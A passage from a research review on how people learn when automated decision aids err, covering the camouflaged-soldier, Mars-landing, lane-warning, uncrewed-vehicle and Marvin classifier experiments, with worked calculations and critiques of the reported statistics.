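In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, drivers kept most of what they had learned for up to a week. On the multiple-choice questions, the illustrated-briefing group dropped from 83% to 76% and the manual group from 66% to 63%, while the simulator group's scores rose slightly. None of these changes was statistically significant. However, drivers took the second quiz immediately after the road test, where they had used both systems and could ask the experimenter for help, which may have refreshed their memory.

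Gaspar and colleagues tested their strong group only on the day of the briefing, so the group's 92% doesn't show what those drivers would have known six months later. They might have done no better than the owners by then. The best evidence over a longer period is still Beggiato and colleagues' road study, in which, within two months, drivers forgot limits they had only read about. Drivers might remember a short briefing on a few situations better than the manual used in that study, or they might forget it just as fast.

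This matters most for limits that depend on the season. Someone who buys a car in May and reads an excellent briefing that week may not drive into fog until October. Zhang and colleagues included fog in their briefing but did not test anyone more than a week later.

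## Telling people why an aid errs: the camouflaged soldier experiments

The briefings for new users of cruise control described situations where the system fails. Another approach is to explain why an aid makes mistakes. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) studied this in *The role of trust in automation reliance* with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. In three studies, the students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, and reported whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave them its own answer.

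At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless they knew why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

Explaining why an aid errs helped people who would otherwise have rejected a good aid, but it also led people to rely on an aid when they should not have.

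### What the students saw and what they expected

In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe the slide task they had used in earlier experiments. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. About half the slides showed one soldier, sometimes easy to spot and sometimes well hidden, and the rest showed only terrain. The experimenters told students that a computer routine, the "contrast detector", scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If it detected a probable soldier, the word "present" appeared with a red circle. Otherwise, "absent" appeared with a green one. Students could take as long as they liked to give their own answer, and they also rated their confidence in it.

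In one experiment, students read that the aid was not perfect and then estimated how many mistakes it would make in 200 slides. On average they expected 14.19 errors, or about 93% correct. Other students, who expected to receive the previous participant's answers instead of a computer's, predicted 46.17 errors, or 77% correct, on a task where guessing would be right half the time.

Researchers now call this high expectation of machines the *perfect automation schema*. The name is a slight exaggeration, since the students expected an error about every 14 slides. An aid that was right 90% of the time would make 20 errors in 200 slides, only about six more than the students expected. That difference seems too small to explain why people would come to distrust a reliable aid.

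Part of the reason may be that students without feedback notice the aid's most obvious mistakes but overlook many of its most useful answers. If a soldier is in plain view and the screen shows "absent", the student knows at once that the aid is wrong. But if the aid finds a soldier the student has missed, the student cannot tell without feedback whether the aid is right or has given a false alarm.

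Feedback removes this problem. But when people expect an aid to be very reliable, one error can still lower their trust far more than one correct answer raises it, as the delta rule predicts.

### Preferring one's own judgement to a better aid

Distrusting a good aid can leave people worse off, as Dzindolet and colleagues found in experiments where students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some students how many errors they and the aid had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the aid's on ten randomly chosen slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

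The stakes were low. A student who was right on 80% of slides could expect to earn $4.00, and relying on an aid that was right on 90% would have earned $4.50. Some students may have been willing to give up 50 cents to be paid for their own work. When the experimenters asked participants for their reasons in one of these experiments, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. About 17% of those with an automated aid gave moral reasons, such as that it was fairer to earn the coupons by their own performance.

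An explanation of the aid's errors could change the minds of students who distrusted it, but it gives the others no reason to choose differently. Students also learn nothing from it about their own mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and tend to overrate themselves. A student could therefore come to think better of the aid and still prefer his or her own answers. In a 2000 experiment, the group found that feedback showing the aid's superior performance, either after each slide or at the end, made students less likely to reject it.

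Trust can also fall without changing how much people rely on automation, and presumably it can recover without changing that either. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, in which they could control each of three subsystems by hand or leave it to the automation. One subsystem failed periodically. Participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure.

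### Excusing errors and locating them

Explaining why an aid errs can make its errors seem excusable, and so make the aid seem more trustworthy in general. An explanation can also help the operator recognize which recommendations to doubt.

The description of the contrast detector shows how close the two can be. A student who knows that the routine looks for human-like contrasts could work out that a shadow might cause a false "present", and that good camouflage might leave too little contrast to detect. A detector that misses a soldier in plain view seems broken, but the mistake is easier to forgive if the student knows that it measures only contrast.

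To use the shadow as a cue, however, the student has to notice it. The slide is visible for less than a second while the student is looking for a soldier, and it is gone by the time the answer is due. A reason "why the aid might err" is a general fact about the aid, and it becomes a cue only if the operator can check whether it applies to each slide.

Suppose a student sees 100 slides and the aid is right on 80 of them. Working alone, the student would also be right on 80% of slides of every kind. After seeing the aid make some errors, the student follows it on only 50 slides, chosen without knowing where it is right, and gets 40 of them correct. The student judges the other 50 alone and gets 40 right, for a total of 80.

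Now suppose the student hears an explanation that makes the aid's errors seem excusable but doesn't help predict them. The student trusts the aid more and follows it on 75 slides, still choosing them without knowing where the aid is right. The aid gets 60 of those right and the student gets 20 of the rest right, so the total is still 80.

In the other case, the explanation also tells the student that the aid is weak on slides with deep shadows, which the student can see. The aid is wrong on 15 of the 25 slides with deep shadows and on only 5 of the other 75. The student follows the aid on those 75 and gets 70 right. Judging the 25 shadowy slides without the aid, the student gets 20 right, which raises the total to 90.

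| | Slides on which the student follows the aid | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Explanation that excuses errors | 75 | 15 | 80 |
| Explanation that locates errors | 75 | 5 | 90 |

A researcher who asked how much the student trusted the aid, or counted how often the student followed it, would find the same improvement from the excuse as from the cue. The difference appears only when the researcher separates the slides where the aid was right from those where it was wrong. The excuse raises the share of advice the student follows from 50% to 75%, whether the advice is right or wrong. The cue raises it from 50% to 88% when the advice is right and lowers it to 25% when the advice is wrong.

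Excusing an aid's errors can still improve results if the aid is more accurate than the person. If the aid in this example were right on 90% of slides, following it on 75 slides instead of 50 would raise the expected number of correct decisions from 85 to 87.5. If it were right on only 60%, the same increase in reliance would lower the number from 70 to 65. An excuse increases reliance on good and bad aids equally, so whoever gives it needs to know whether the aid is more accurate than the person.

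Knowing where an aid is likely to err helps only if the operator does better than the aid in those cases. Suppose shadows fool both the detector and the student, who gets only 10 of the 25 shadowy slides right and 70 of the other 75. Knowing the cue then brings no gain, because the student judges the shadowy slides as poorly as the aid does. This is a real possibility with camouflage, which is meant to deceive human eyes.

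### Which effect the explanation had

Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that the explanation raised students' trust in the aid and reliance on it, even where these were unwarranted. If students had learned to spot the aid's errors, they should have relied on it more where it was right and less where it was wrong. Some may have learned a little about where it failed, but the results fit better with the idea that the explanation mainly made its errors easier to excuse.

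So reliance did rise when it should not have. In the group's earlier framework, relying on an aid counts as *misuse* if the person would do better by ignoring it. This is close to what earlier sections called overreliance, although misuse can also mean relying on the aid as a whole, not just following a particular wrong answer. An explanation that corrects disuse may cause misuse instead, and an experimenter who measured only trust would count either result as a success.

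In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, the correct description of cruise control named the situations in which the system might fail. Drivers who read it could therefore both excuse the failures and tell where to expect them, which may be why they became more watchful in those situations without losing trust.

Other information can make people rely on an aid more without helping them recognise its errors. People who have heard many false alarms tend to ignore the next one, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced this effect. That helps if the alarm is usually right, but listeners still cannot tell a false alarm from a real one.

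### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* reports a related experiment in which 91 students judged 226 slides of the same terrain. Some worked without an aid, and the others saw the answer of an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time before giving their own. At every level of reliability, students were more likely to follow wrong advice (misuse) than to reject right advice (disuse). Overall, the chance of an error was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right.

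Dzindolet and colleagues calculated these error rates with a method from signal detection theory that uses students' confidence as well as their answers. The error rate is the chance that a student rates an empty slide as more likely to contain a soldier than a slide that does contain one. Someone who guessed throughout would have an error rate of 50%.

The 27% and 13% figures also measure how often students went wrong per opportunity, not the total number of mistakes. A good aid gives people few chances to follow wrong advice and many chances to reject right advice. The table applies both figures to 200 slides as if they were ordinary error rates.

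| How often the aid is right | Errors from agreeing with wrong advice | Errors from rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.4 | 23.4 |
| 75% | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| 60% | 21.6 | 15.6 |

With the best aid, students would get about four times as many answers wrong by rejecting right advice as by accepting wrong advice (misuse). A trainer who read only that misuse was more common might warn students to be more sceptical, which could make their results worse.

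As with other measures based on agreement, it is also uncertain how much of the 27% came from following the aid. If the slides the aid got wrong were also harder for people, students would make more errors on them even without its advice.

More surprisingly, students misused an aid that was right 60% of the time about as readily as one that was right 90% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues note that students learned about the aid's reliability early on, and suggest that feedback after every slide might have made a difference. Being told once how often an aid is right may do little to change how people use it 100 slides later.

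This experiment seems to contradict the ones in which 81% of students preferred their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast to timing. If people see the aid's answer first, they may use it as a shortcut instead of searching carefully, a tendency called *automation bias*. They can't do this if they have already committed to an answer. But the experiments also differed in what students had to decide. In this one, they answered slide by slide, while in the others they made a single choice about whose answers would earn them coupons. A person might well accept the aid's advice on a blurry slide but still choose to be paid for their own answers.

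### Do people really expect machines to be perfect?

The evidence on what people expect of machines was mixed from the start. Dzindolet and colleagues cite work from 1973 in which people began with negative expectations of automation. In their own comparison, the human was the previous participant, probably another student with no training in finding soldiers.

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested whether trust in advice depends on the adviser's expertise as well as on whether the adviser is human. In an online experiment with a simulated X-ray task, they told each participant that the advice came from either an artificial intelligence, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. This agrees with the earlier finding that students expected more of a computer than of another participant,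 but it suggests that those students were comparing the computer with an amateur. People may expect a machine to perform well, but not better than a specialist.

The participants first received perfect advice, then advice with failures, then perfect advice again. Their trust rose, fell and recovered in the usual way, and Rieger and colleagues found no difference in how readily people forgave the three kinds of adviser. This challenges the idea that people judge machines' errors especially harshly because they expected perfection, but not the finding that visible errors reduce trust. The recovery also shows that an aid can regain trust just by working well again, though neither a run of correct answers nor an excuse helps people predict where the next error will be.

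People who don't know where an aid fails can still use it more selectively if they know where they themselves fail. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues told participants exactly how accurate an algorithm was and gave them training and feedback that let them judge their own skill. Participants then tended to ignore the algorithm when the task was easy and rely on it when it was hard.

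Suppose an algorithm is right 75% of the time on every kind of trial, while a person is right on 95% of easy trials and 55% of hard ones. If half the trials are easy, each would score 75% alone. By following the algorithm only on hard trials, the person scores 85%. But if the algorithm is also right on 95% of easy trials and 55% of hard ones, the same strategy brings no gain. To tell which case applies, the person needs separate accuracy figures for easy and hard trials, or needs to see the conditions behind each recommendation, as with the context information in the Mars landing experiments.

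## Showing the conditions an aid depends on: the Mars landing experiments

Knowing why an aid might err is useful only if the operator can check whether that reason applies to the case at hand. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a more direct approach, showing operators the conditions themselves. In online experiments, people with no special knowledge of spaceflight decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an aid. Some of them first saw the facts behind the advice, which were the satellite positions, the weather and the probe's entry angle. In the later experiments, the aid failed in particular weather, but nobody told the participants about this.

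### One trial

The participant plays the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars. In a full trial, he or she first looks at three screens of context information. One shows how many navigation satellites cover the landing site (two is bad, three is acceptable and five is very good). Another shows dust storms in the area, and the last shows the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. The participant judges whether these conditions are safe or risky, and the aid, called the AI Mission Computer, then does the same.

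Next, the participant sees a proposed flight path in six charts. They show speed at each altitude, heating rate, heat load, acceleration, the route over the ground and the confidence in a successful landing. Shading marks safe, risky and dangerous values. The participant makes an initial decision to execute the landing or abort it. The aid then recommends one or the other, and the participant makes a final decision.

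Participants who got no context information went straight to the charts. Of those who did get it, some only viewed the three context screens, while others also had to answer a question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. In every condition, half the participants also had to mark each of the six charts "good", "bad" or "maybe".

Everyone watched training videos and completed six practice rounds with feedback on whether their decisions were right. They then completed ten test trials without feedback or a time limit. The "AI" was a script with fixed answers, so the researchers could control exactly when it was wrong.

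Only people who did well enough in practice went on to the test. In the first experiment, they had to get two of the last three practice landings right and answer five of six questions about the context, according to Srivastava and Feigh's conference slides (2022). The results therefore describe people who had already grasped the task. The pass mark could also have made the groups less alike if practice was harder with the extra screens and more people failed in one group than another.

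### An aid that was always right

In the first experiment in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2022) gave 90 people an aid that never erred. The answers participants gave before seeing its advice matched that advice on 60% to 85% of trials without context information and on 80% to 95% with it. Since the aid was always right, the higher agreement means that the context helped people judge the landing.

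After seeing the advice, all the groups agreed with the aid about 90% of the time. People without context changed their minds more often, which Srivastava and colleagues describe as a tendency to over-rely on the aid. But this aid gave no wrong advice, so every switch to its answer corrected a mistake.

People without context also had more mistakes to correct. If we take the middle of each range as a rough average, accuracy rose from about 72% to 90% without context, and from about 87% to 90% with it. The first group must have changed at least 18 decisions in 100, and the second at least 3. A difference would appear even if both groups were equally willing to take advice, though its size might differ. The experiment shows that context improved first decisions, but not whether it protects people from bad advice, because the aid was never wrong.

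### An aid that failed in certain weather

The second experiment dealt with this problem. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, gave another 90 people the same task with an aid that was right on 60% of trials.

The researchers expected a well-informed participant to agree with this aid 60% of the time. That is a weak test because the overall rate doesn't show whether people agreed with the aid when it was right. Over ten trials, a person who agrees only on the six the aid gets right makes no mistakes, while someone who agrees on the four it gets wrong and on two others makes eight, yet both agree 60% of the time. So it is not surprising that context information had no statistically significant effect on overall agreement, before or after people saw the advice.

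The difference appeared when Srivastava and colleagues separated the trials on which the aid was wrong from those on which it was right. People with more context followed wrong advice significantly less often, with agreement falling towards 40%, while their agreement with correct advice rose towards 100%. Context therefore helped people tell correct advice from wrong, since an explanation that merely excused the aid's errors would have raised agreement with both.

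Even so, 40% is a lot of wrong advice to follow, especially since the researchers designed the errors so that novices could detect them.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) reports the last experiment in the series, which compared context information with explanations. Srivastava and Feigh analysed data from 180 people in four groups, all of whom used the aid that was right 60% of the time. The explanation was one sentence, shown with the aid's advice, that named two or three of the charts as the reason for the advice.

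| Group | Saw satellites, weather and entry angle | Saw a reason with the advice | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | No | No | About 70% |
| Context information | Yes | No | About 80% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | About 80% |
| Both | Yes | Yes | About 80% |

Participants given either kind of support made about one more correct decision in ten, and those given both did no better. The differences between the three supported groups were not statistically significant. Participants without support still did better than the 60% they would have scored by always following the aid, so they must have learned something from the charts.

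The mistakes that supported participants still made came mostly from accepting bad advice rather than rejecting good advice. If they followed the aid on 40% of the trials where it was wrong, they made 1.6 mistakes in every ten decisions this way. They made about two in ten altogether, so accepting bad advice accounted for roughly four fifths of their mistakes.

Explanations may have done unusually well because of how Srivastava and Feigh wrote them. Each explanation cited charts that supported the aid's advice when the aid was right, and charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the advice when it was wrong. Suppose the aid advises landing because of the heat load, and the heat-load chart is in the danger zone. A participant who checks the chart can see at once that something is wrong. An explanation from a real system might instead cite only the evidence that favours its answer.

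### Deference to the aid

Explanations and context had similar effects on final scores, but seemed to have different effects on how much people deferred to the aid. Srivastava and Feigh counted how often participants changed their first decision to match the aid's advice. Participants given only an explanation did so slightly more often than those given context, with or without an explanation. The researchers concluded that explanations increase reliance on the aid, while context supports people's own judgement.

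The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks in print. The paper reports an F statistic of 3.469, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom, and a p-value far below 0.0001. (F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and p is the chance of differences at least this large if the support made no difference.) But that F gives a p-value of about 0.017, so one of the two printed numbers must be a mistake. A p-value of 0.017 still passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but it means that chance alone would produce such a result in about one experiment in 60, rather than in fewer than one in 10,000. The test also covers all four groups at once, so it does not establish that explanations and context differ from each other.

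The groups with no support and with only context came from the earlier experiment. Srivastava and Feigh recruited the groups with explanations later, so random assignment could not even out differences between the earlier and later participants. The fairest comparison is between the two new groups, one given only an explanation and the other given both an explanation and context. The group given both deferred less, which fits the researchers' conclusion, but the difference was slight.

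It is also unclear whether more deference was bad. Participants who got context received it before their first decision, whereas explanations came afterward. Suppose two participants see the same ten trials, and the aid is wrong on four. The first has context, gets nine landings right at once and never changes a decision. The second has no context and gets seven right, then explanations lead this participant to correct two mistakes on trials where the aid was right. Both end with nine correct decisions and have followed wrong advice once, but the published measure would show two deferrals to the aid for the second participant and none for the first.

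Showing that explanations cause overreliance would require counting only the switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Srivastava and Feigh knew on which trials the aid was wrong, so they could count these switches from their data.

### Did participants know when the aid would err?

The claim that participants in these experiments worked out where the aid failed is the most interesting one for anyone who wants to replace experience with cues. The abstract of *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024), the journal article on the first two experiments, reports that participants could "pinpoint the limitations and boundaries" of the aid. Srivastava and Feigh likewise write that people with context were better able to pinpoint the conditions in which the AI erred. If so, people learned where the aid failed within 16 trials, helped only by a display of the relevant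 conditions.

However, none of the measures required participants to say when the aid failed. In the 2024 comparison, Srivastava and Feigh recorded agreement with the aid, correct decisions, changed decisions and time per trial, and used questionnaires to measure trust and workload. Participants did not have to name the bad weather or predict whether the aid would be right in a dust storm. The claim rests on the finding that people with context followed wrong advice less often.

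Context information could also reduce overreliance without teaching participants anything about the aid, because it makes landings easier to judge. Like the radiologist who knows the right diagnosis, a participant who is good at judging landings will reject bad advice because it contradicts what the charts and the weather suggest.

The group that received only explanations offers the best evidence for this second reading. These participants never saw the weather screen, so they could not learn that the aid failed in certain weather. They still decided correctly about 80% of the time, as often as the people who saw the weather on every trial. Good performance on this task evidently did not require knowing the condition in which the aid failed.

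The context groups also received a reliable piece of advice that the other groups lacked before they received the aid's unreliable recommendation. After they judged whether conditions were safe, the aid gave its own assessment, which Srivastava and colleagues made correct every time in all the experiments. If the aid rated the conditions as risky and then recommended a landing, these participants could notice the contradiction without having seen any pattern in its errors.

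Careful attention to the charts seems to have helped too, although marking a chart as dangerous gives a person information about the landing, not about the aid's weaknesses. According to the statistical table in the 2024 paper, having to mark each chart significantly affected the number of correct decisions (p = 0.0137), but according to the text, only the type of support did. The table doesn't show the direction of the effect, but in the earlier experiment with the unreliable aid, people who marked the charts tended to do better.

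Srivastava and Feigh also report that participants without support took roughly three seconds per trial, which is very little time for six charts. If the figure is right, some of the benefit of any support may have come from making people slow down and look at the charts.

Some participants may well have noticed that the aid did badly in certain weather. Its errors were frequent and always came in the same conditions, and participants who had context could see the relevant screen. After each practice round, participants learned whether their decision had been right. They got no such feedback during the ten test trials, so they could recognise an error only by judging the landing correctly themselves. The possibility that participants noticed the pattern makes the two explanations hard to separate. Srivastava and colleagues write that they could not directly verify that context improved people's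 awareness of the situation, or separate its effect from that of their mental model.

A small change to the experiment could show whether participants had learned the aid's error boundary or had only judged each landing on its merits. After the ten trials, the researchers could show participants only the weather screen and ask whether the aid's advice would be right. Only those who had learned the boundary would answer well, because the others would have to guess. Alternatively, the researchers could include a few trials in which the aid gives correct advice in weather that usually makes it fail. Participants who relied on the charts would accept that advice, while those who had learned the aid's weakness would be suspicious of it.

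The answer matters because the two skills are useful in different circumstances. Being better at judging the task helps only if the operator has the display, time to read it and enough ability to check the aid's work. If operators could always do that, they would hardly need the aid. Knowing that the aid fails in dust storms helps even when the charts are too difficult to judge, because the operator can turn to another source of advice or wait for the storm to pass.

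The trust ratings do not suggest that participants learned much about the aid either. Srivastava and colleagues write that context "accurately calibrated" people's trust, but people with and without context did not differ significantly in how they rated the unreliable aid's capabilities (p = 0.48). In the 2024 comparison, after ten trials with an aid that was wrong on four of them, every group still trusted it slightly, with average ratings close to 1 on a scale from −3 to 3.

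### From novices and frequent errors to real operators

The aid's high error rate makes the experiments hard to apply to real systems. Ten trials with a good commercial product would usually contain no failures, so an operator might look at the weather screen every day without seeing a reason to connect it with the aid's advice. The display may still help that operator judge the landing, and the experiments provide better evidence for this benefit than for helping the operator judge the aid's advice.

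The form of the context information seems to matter less. In another experiment in the series, the researchers varied how abstract the information was. Srivastava and Feigh report that performance and trust did not drop at any level of abstraction.

People with context or explanations reported more mental demand than those without support. Context made the task less frustrating when the aid was always correct, but not when it was unreliable.

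Professionals might use the same information differently, since they already know which conditions matter. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a study of 32 professional pilots deciding whether to divert a flight. It compared a system that recommends an option with *continuous support*, which helps pilots throughout the decision instead of giving them an answer. Continuous support helped them reason forward from the situation and think beyond the limits of the system. They also decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. The pilots' comments suggested that designers should concentrate on helping them gather information quickly. This agrees with the Georgia Tech researchers' view that people should see the situation before they see the advice. The study provides evidence about how pilots decide, but not about whether they could predict when such a system would be wrong.

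### Warnings about lane lines

The Mars participants had to work out for themselves whether the conditions they saw affected the aid. A car can make this easier by warning the driver whenever the automation has difficulty. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues tested whether drivers who receive such warnings come to understand the system better.

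Forty-eight drivers with no experience of this kind of automation each took four drives of about 15 minutes in a simulator at Texas A&M University, two with a *Level 3* system and two with a *Level 4* system. Both levels steer and control the speed on certain roads, but a Level 3 system may need the driver to take over when it can't handle a situation, while a Level 4 system can bring the car to safety by itself.

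Each drive included four situations that were difficult for the automation, such as dirt over the lane lines in a curve, old lane lines still visible beside new ones, or a motorcycle moving into the lane. The dashboard icon stayed green throughout for half the drivers, while for the other half it turned yellow and flashed in these situations, and two beeps sounded. These drivers got about 16 warnings over the four drives and did not have to respond to them.

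The drivers answered the same questionnaire six times, and the warnings had no detectable effect on how much they knew. The two groups' average scores were almost identical (F = 0.007, p = 0.93), though with 24 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Manser and colleagues mention some advantage only in the motorcycle situation.

With a training video before the first drive, the average questionnaire score rose from 43.5% to 60.7%. Much of this gain had little to do with the system's limits. Three of the 11 questions were about how to operate the system, and the score on those rose by 34 points. If each question counted equally, those three account for about nine of the 17 points gained, and the score on the other eight rose by about 11 points. Some of the gain may also have come from taking the questionnaire a second time, and there was no group without the video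 to check this.

Drivers may have learned so little from the warnings for several reasons. The warnings all looked and sounded the same, so a driver had to notice the faded line or the motorcycle and connect it with the beeps. Drivers without warnings could also see and feel the Level 3 car drift in its lane or follow the motorcycle too closely. In the Level 4 car, nothing went wrong after the warnings, so a driver who got about eight of them could reasonably conclude that they weren't important.

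Driving with the Level 3 system did not help much either. Drivers scored 63% after their first drive with it and 58% after the second, a change that was not statistically significant. For the Level 4 system, which handled every situation well, the scores were 69% and 74%. A system that always works seemed easier to understand, or at least to answer questions about, than one that sometimes doesn't.

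A warning may be useful even if it teaches the driver nothing lasting. Its main purpose is to make the driver look up in time, which a questionnaire after the drive cannot measure. Manser and colleagues left for later publications how drivers reacted to a failure of the Level 3 system and the results of a task that measured where they directed their attention. The warnings may have kept drivers aware of the situation by giving them context, but they found no sign that the warnings improved drivers' mental models.

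### Showing the aid's reasoning and its confidence

A display can also show how the aid reached its answer, or how likely that answer is to be right. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested both kinds of information with 131 undergraduates. In each of 200 trials, a student had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Rain and other factors along the route could change any of these values. The aid recommended a vehicle and was right 75% of the time. After every trial, the students learned whether the aid had been right.

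For 100 trials, the display showed only how much weight each quality carried in the decision. For the other 100, it also showed the aid's calculations, including the factors it had taken into account. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its graph, so a student who compared the graph with the map could find the mistake. The researchers also included some trials in which the aid made a mistake but still reached the correct answer, so students could not just reject the advice whenever they spotted an error.

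About half the students also saw a label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the aid was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Each label appeared on half the trials, and the students knew what the labels meant.

The table shows how often students accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. The last column combines the two, weighted by how often the aid was right in each case.

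| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 86% | 72% | 82.5% |
| Weights and calculations | 91% | 73% | 86.5% |
| Labelled "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 82% |
| Labelled "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 88% |

(The first table of results in the article had the 86% and 91% for the two kinds of display the wrong way round, which Tatasciore and colleagues corrected in 2025.)

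When students saw the calculations, they accepted good advice more often and decided about a second faster. But they still followed wrong advice more than a quarter of the time, even though the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that showing an aid's reasoning may lead people to over-rely on it when it is wrong. In this experiment, students rejected wrong advice about equally often with and without the calculations, so the display did not increase over-reliance. If it had only made the aid seem more trustworthy, students should have rejected wrong advice less often.

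Perhaps it is easier to confirm a correct calculation than to find the error in a wrong one. A student who sees the expected symbols and numbers can accept the advice quickly, while a missing symbol is easy to overlook.

The confidence labels changed when students followed the aid's advice. When the label showed only moderate confidence, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. When it showed high confidence, they accepted more of both. These effects roughly cancelled out, so students with labels made about as many correct decisions as students without them.

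The label was an accurate cue to when the aid was more likely to be wrong, but students had little to gain from using it. In practice trials without the aid, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time. If they had followed every "highly confident" recommendation, which was right 90% of the time, and ignored the aid on all other trials, they would have been right about 86.5% of the time overall, only slightly more often than by working alone. A label that means 60% accuracy gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the advice or which choice is better.

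A stronger cue can work better. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their results with a 2006 experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots advice about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's confidence from moment to moment were less likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it. Some pilots reported doing this, which meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was right.

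Tatasciore and colleagues measured students' decisions but not what they knew about the aid, while Manser and colleagues' published results cover what drivers knew but not how they reacted. The vehicle experiment could still provide a clue about lasting knowledge because the researchers varied the order of the displays. Some students worked with the aid's calculations for 100 trials and then without them for the next 100. If these students had learned what kinds of mistakes the aid makes, they should have rejected more of its wrong advice in their second 100 trials than students who started without the calculations did in their first 100. The comparison would have to allow for the extra 100 trials of practice, which could produce some improvement on their own.

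## Describing where an image or text classifier fails

The Mars landing experiments could not separate people who had learned where the aid failed from people who had become better at judging landings. Bansal and colleagues, who defined the error boundary, avoided this problem by inventing a task that nobody could learn. Online workers played a game in which objects of various shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The game assigned the true labels at random, so practice could not help anyone spot a defect. But Marvin's errors followed a rule, so it might, for example, be wrong about every small circle.

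Marvin is a simplified *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A real classifier might identify the bird in a photograph or flag a hotel review as fake.

For each object, the worker could accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who accepts everything breaks even:

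0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object

A worker who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong earns 3.2 cents per object on average, so earnings are a fairly direct measure of what workers have learned about the aid.

### Short rules and reliable rules

An error boundary is *parsimonious* if a short description captures it. "Small circles" is more parsimonious than "red squares or small circles" because it takes one combination of features instead of two. *Stochasticity* is the degree to which errors depart from the description. If a classifier is wrong about every small circle and right about everything else, its boundary is not stochastic. Real boundaries are usually stochastic, partly because people and programs use different information. Two patients may look alike to a doctor but different to a program that has their full test results, so the program's errors seem random to the doctor.

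Suppose 20 of 100 objects are small circles. The table applies four degrees of stochasticity from the experiment to these circles. The last column shows what a worker earns by pressing "compute" for small circles and accepting Marvin's label for everything else.

| What Marvin gets wrong | Errors on 20 small circles | Errors on 80 other objects | Earnings of a worker who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
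| All small circles, nothing else | 20 | 0 | $3.20 |
| 85% of small circles, nothing else | 17 | 0 | $3.20 |
| 70% of small circles, nothing else | 14 | 0 | $3.20 |
| 85% of small circles, 15% of the rest | 17 | 12 | $0.80 |

When Marvin erred on only one side of the boundary, as in the first three rows, more and more workers made the right choice as the game went on. Learning was harder when the rule was less reliable. When Marvin erred on both sides, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed close to 50%.

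The payoffs partly explain that last result. In the fourth row, each accepted label outside the small circles earns only 1 cent on average and could cost 16 cents, so a cautious worker might know the rule and still press "compute" every time.

Bansal and colleagues also traced how one worker learned that Marvin failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles only. She then made several mistakes on small blue circles before she overrode Marvin on those too. After one more mistake with a red one, she ignored colour and made no further errors. Most of her mistakes came in the first 45 rounds. Her first rule was too narrow, but a worker can also form a rule that is too broad and distrust Marvin on all small shapes.

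Workers scored lower when the rule had two combinations instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. Extra features matter because they increase the number of possible rules. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 two-feature rules such as "small circle", and six features allow 60. However, with the number of visible features held constant, scores rose when a single combination included more of them. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. An AI that fails only on small red circles puts less of a worker's score at risk than one that fails on all small circles.

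These results probably overstate how well people learn. Each version of the game had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. Some of the dropped workers may have tried and failed to learn the rule.

More recent experiments suggest that a short, reliable rule can still be hard to learn. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, many people never learned to use the reversed confidence score, even though an ideal observer could have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones 97% of the time.

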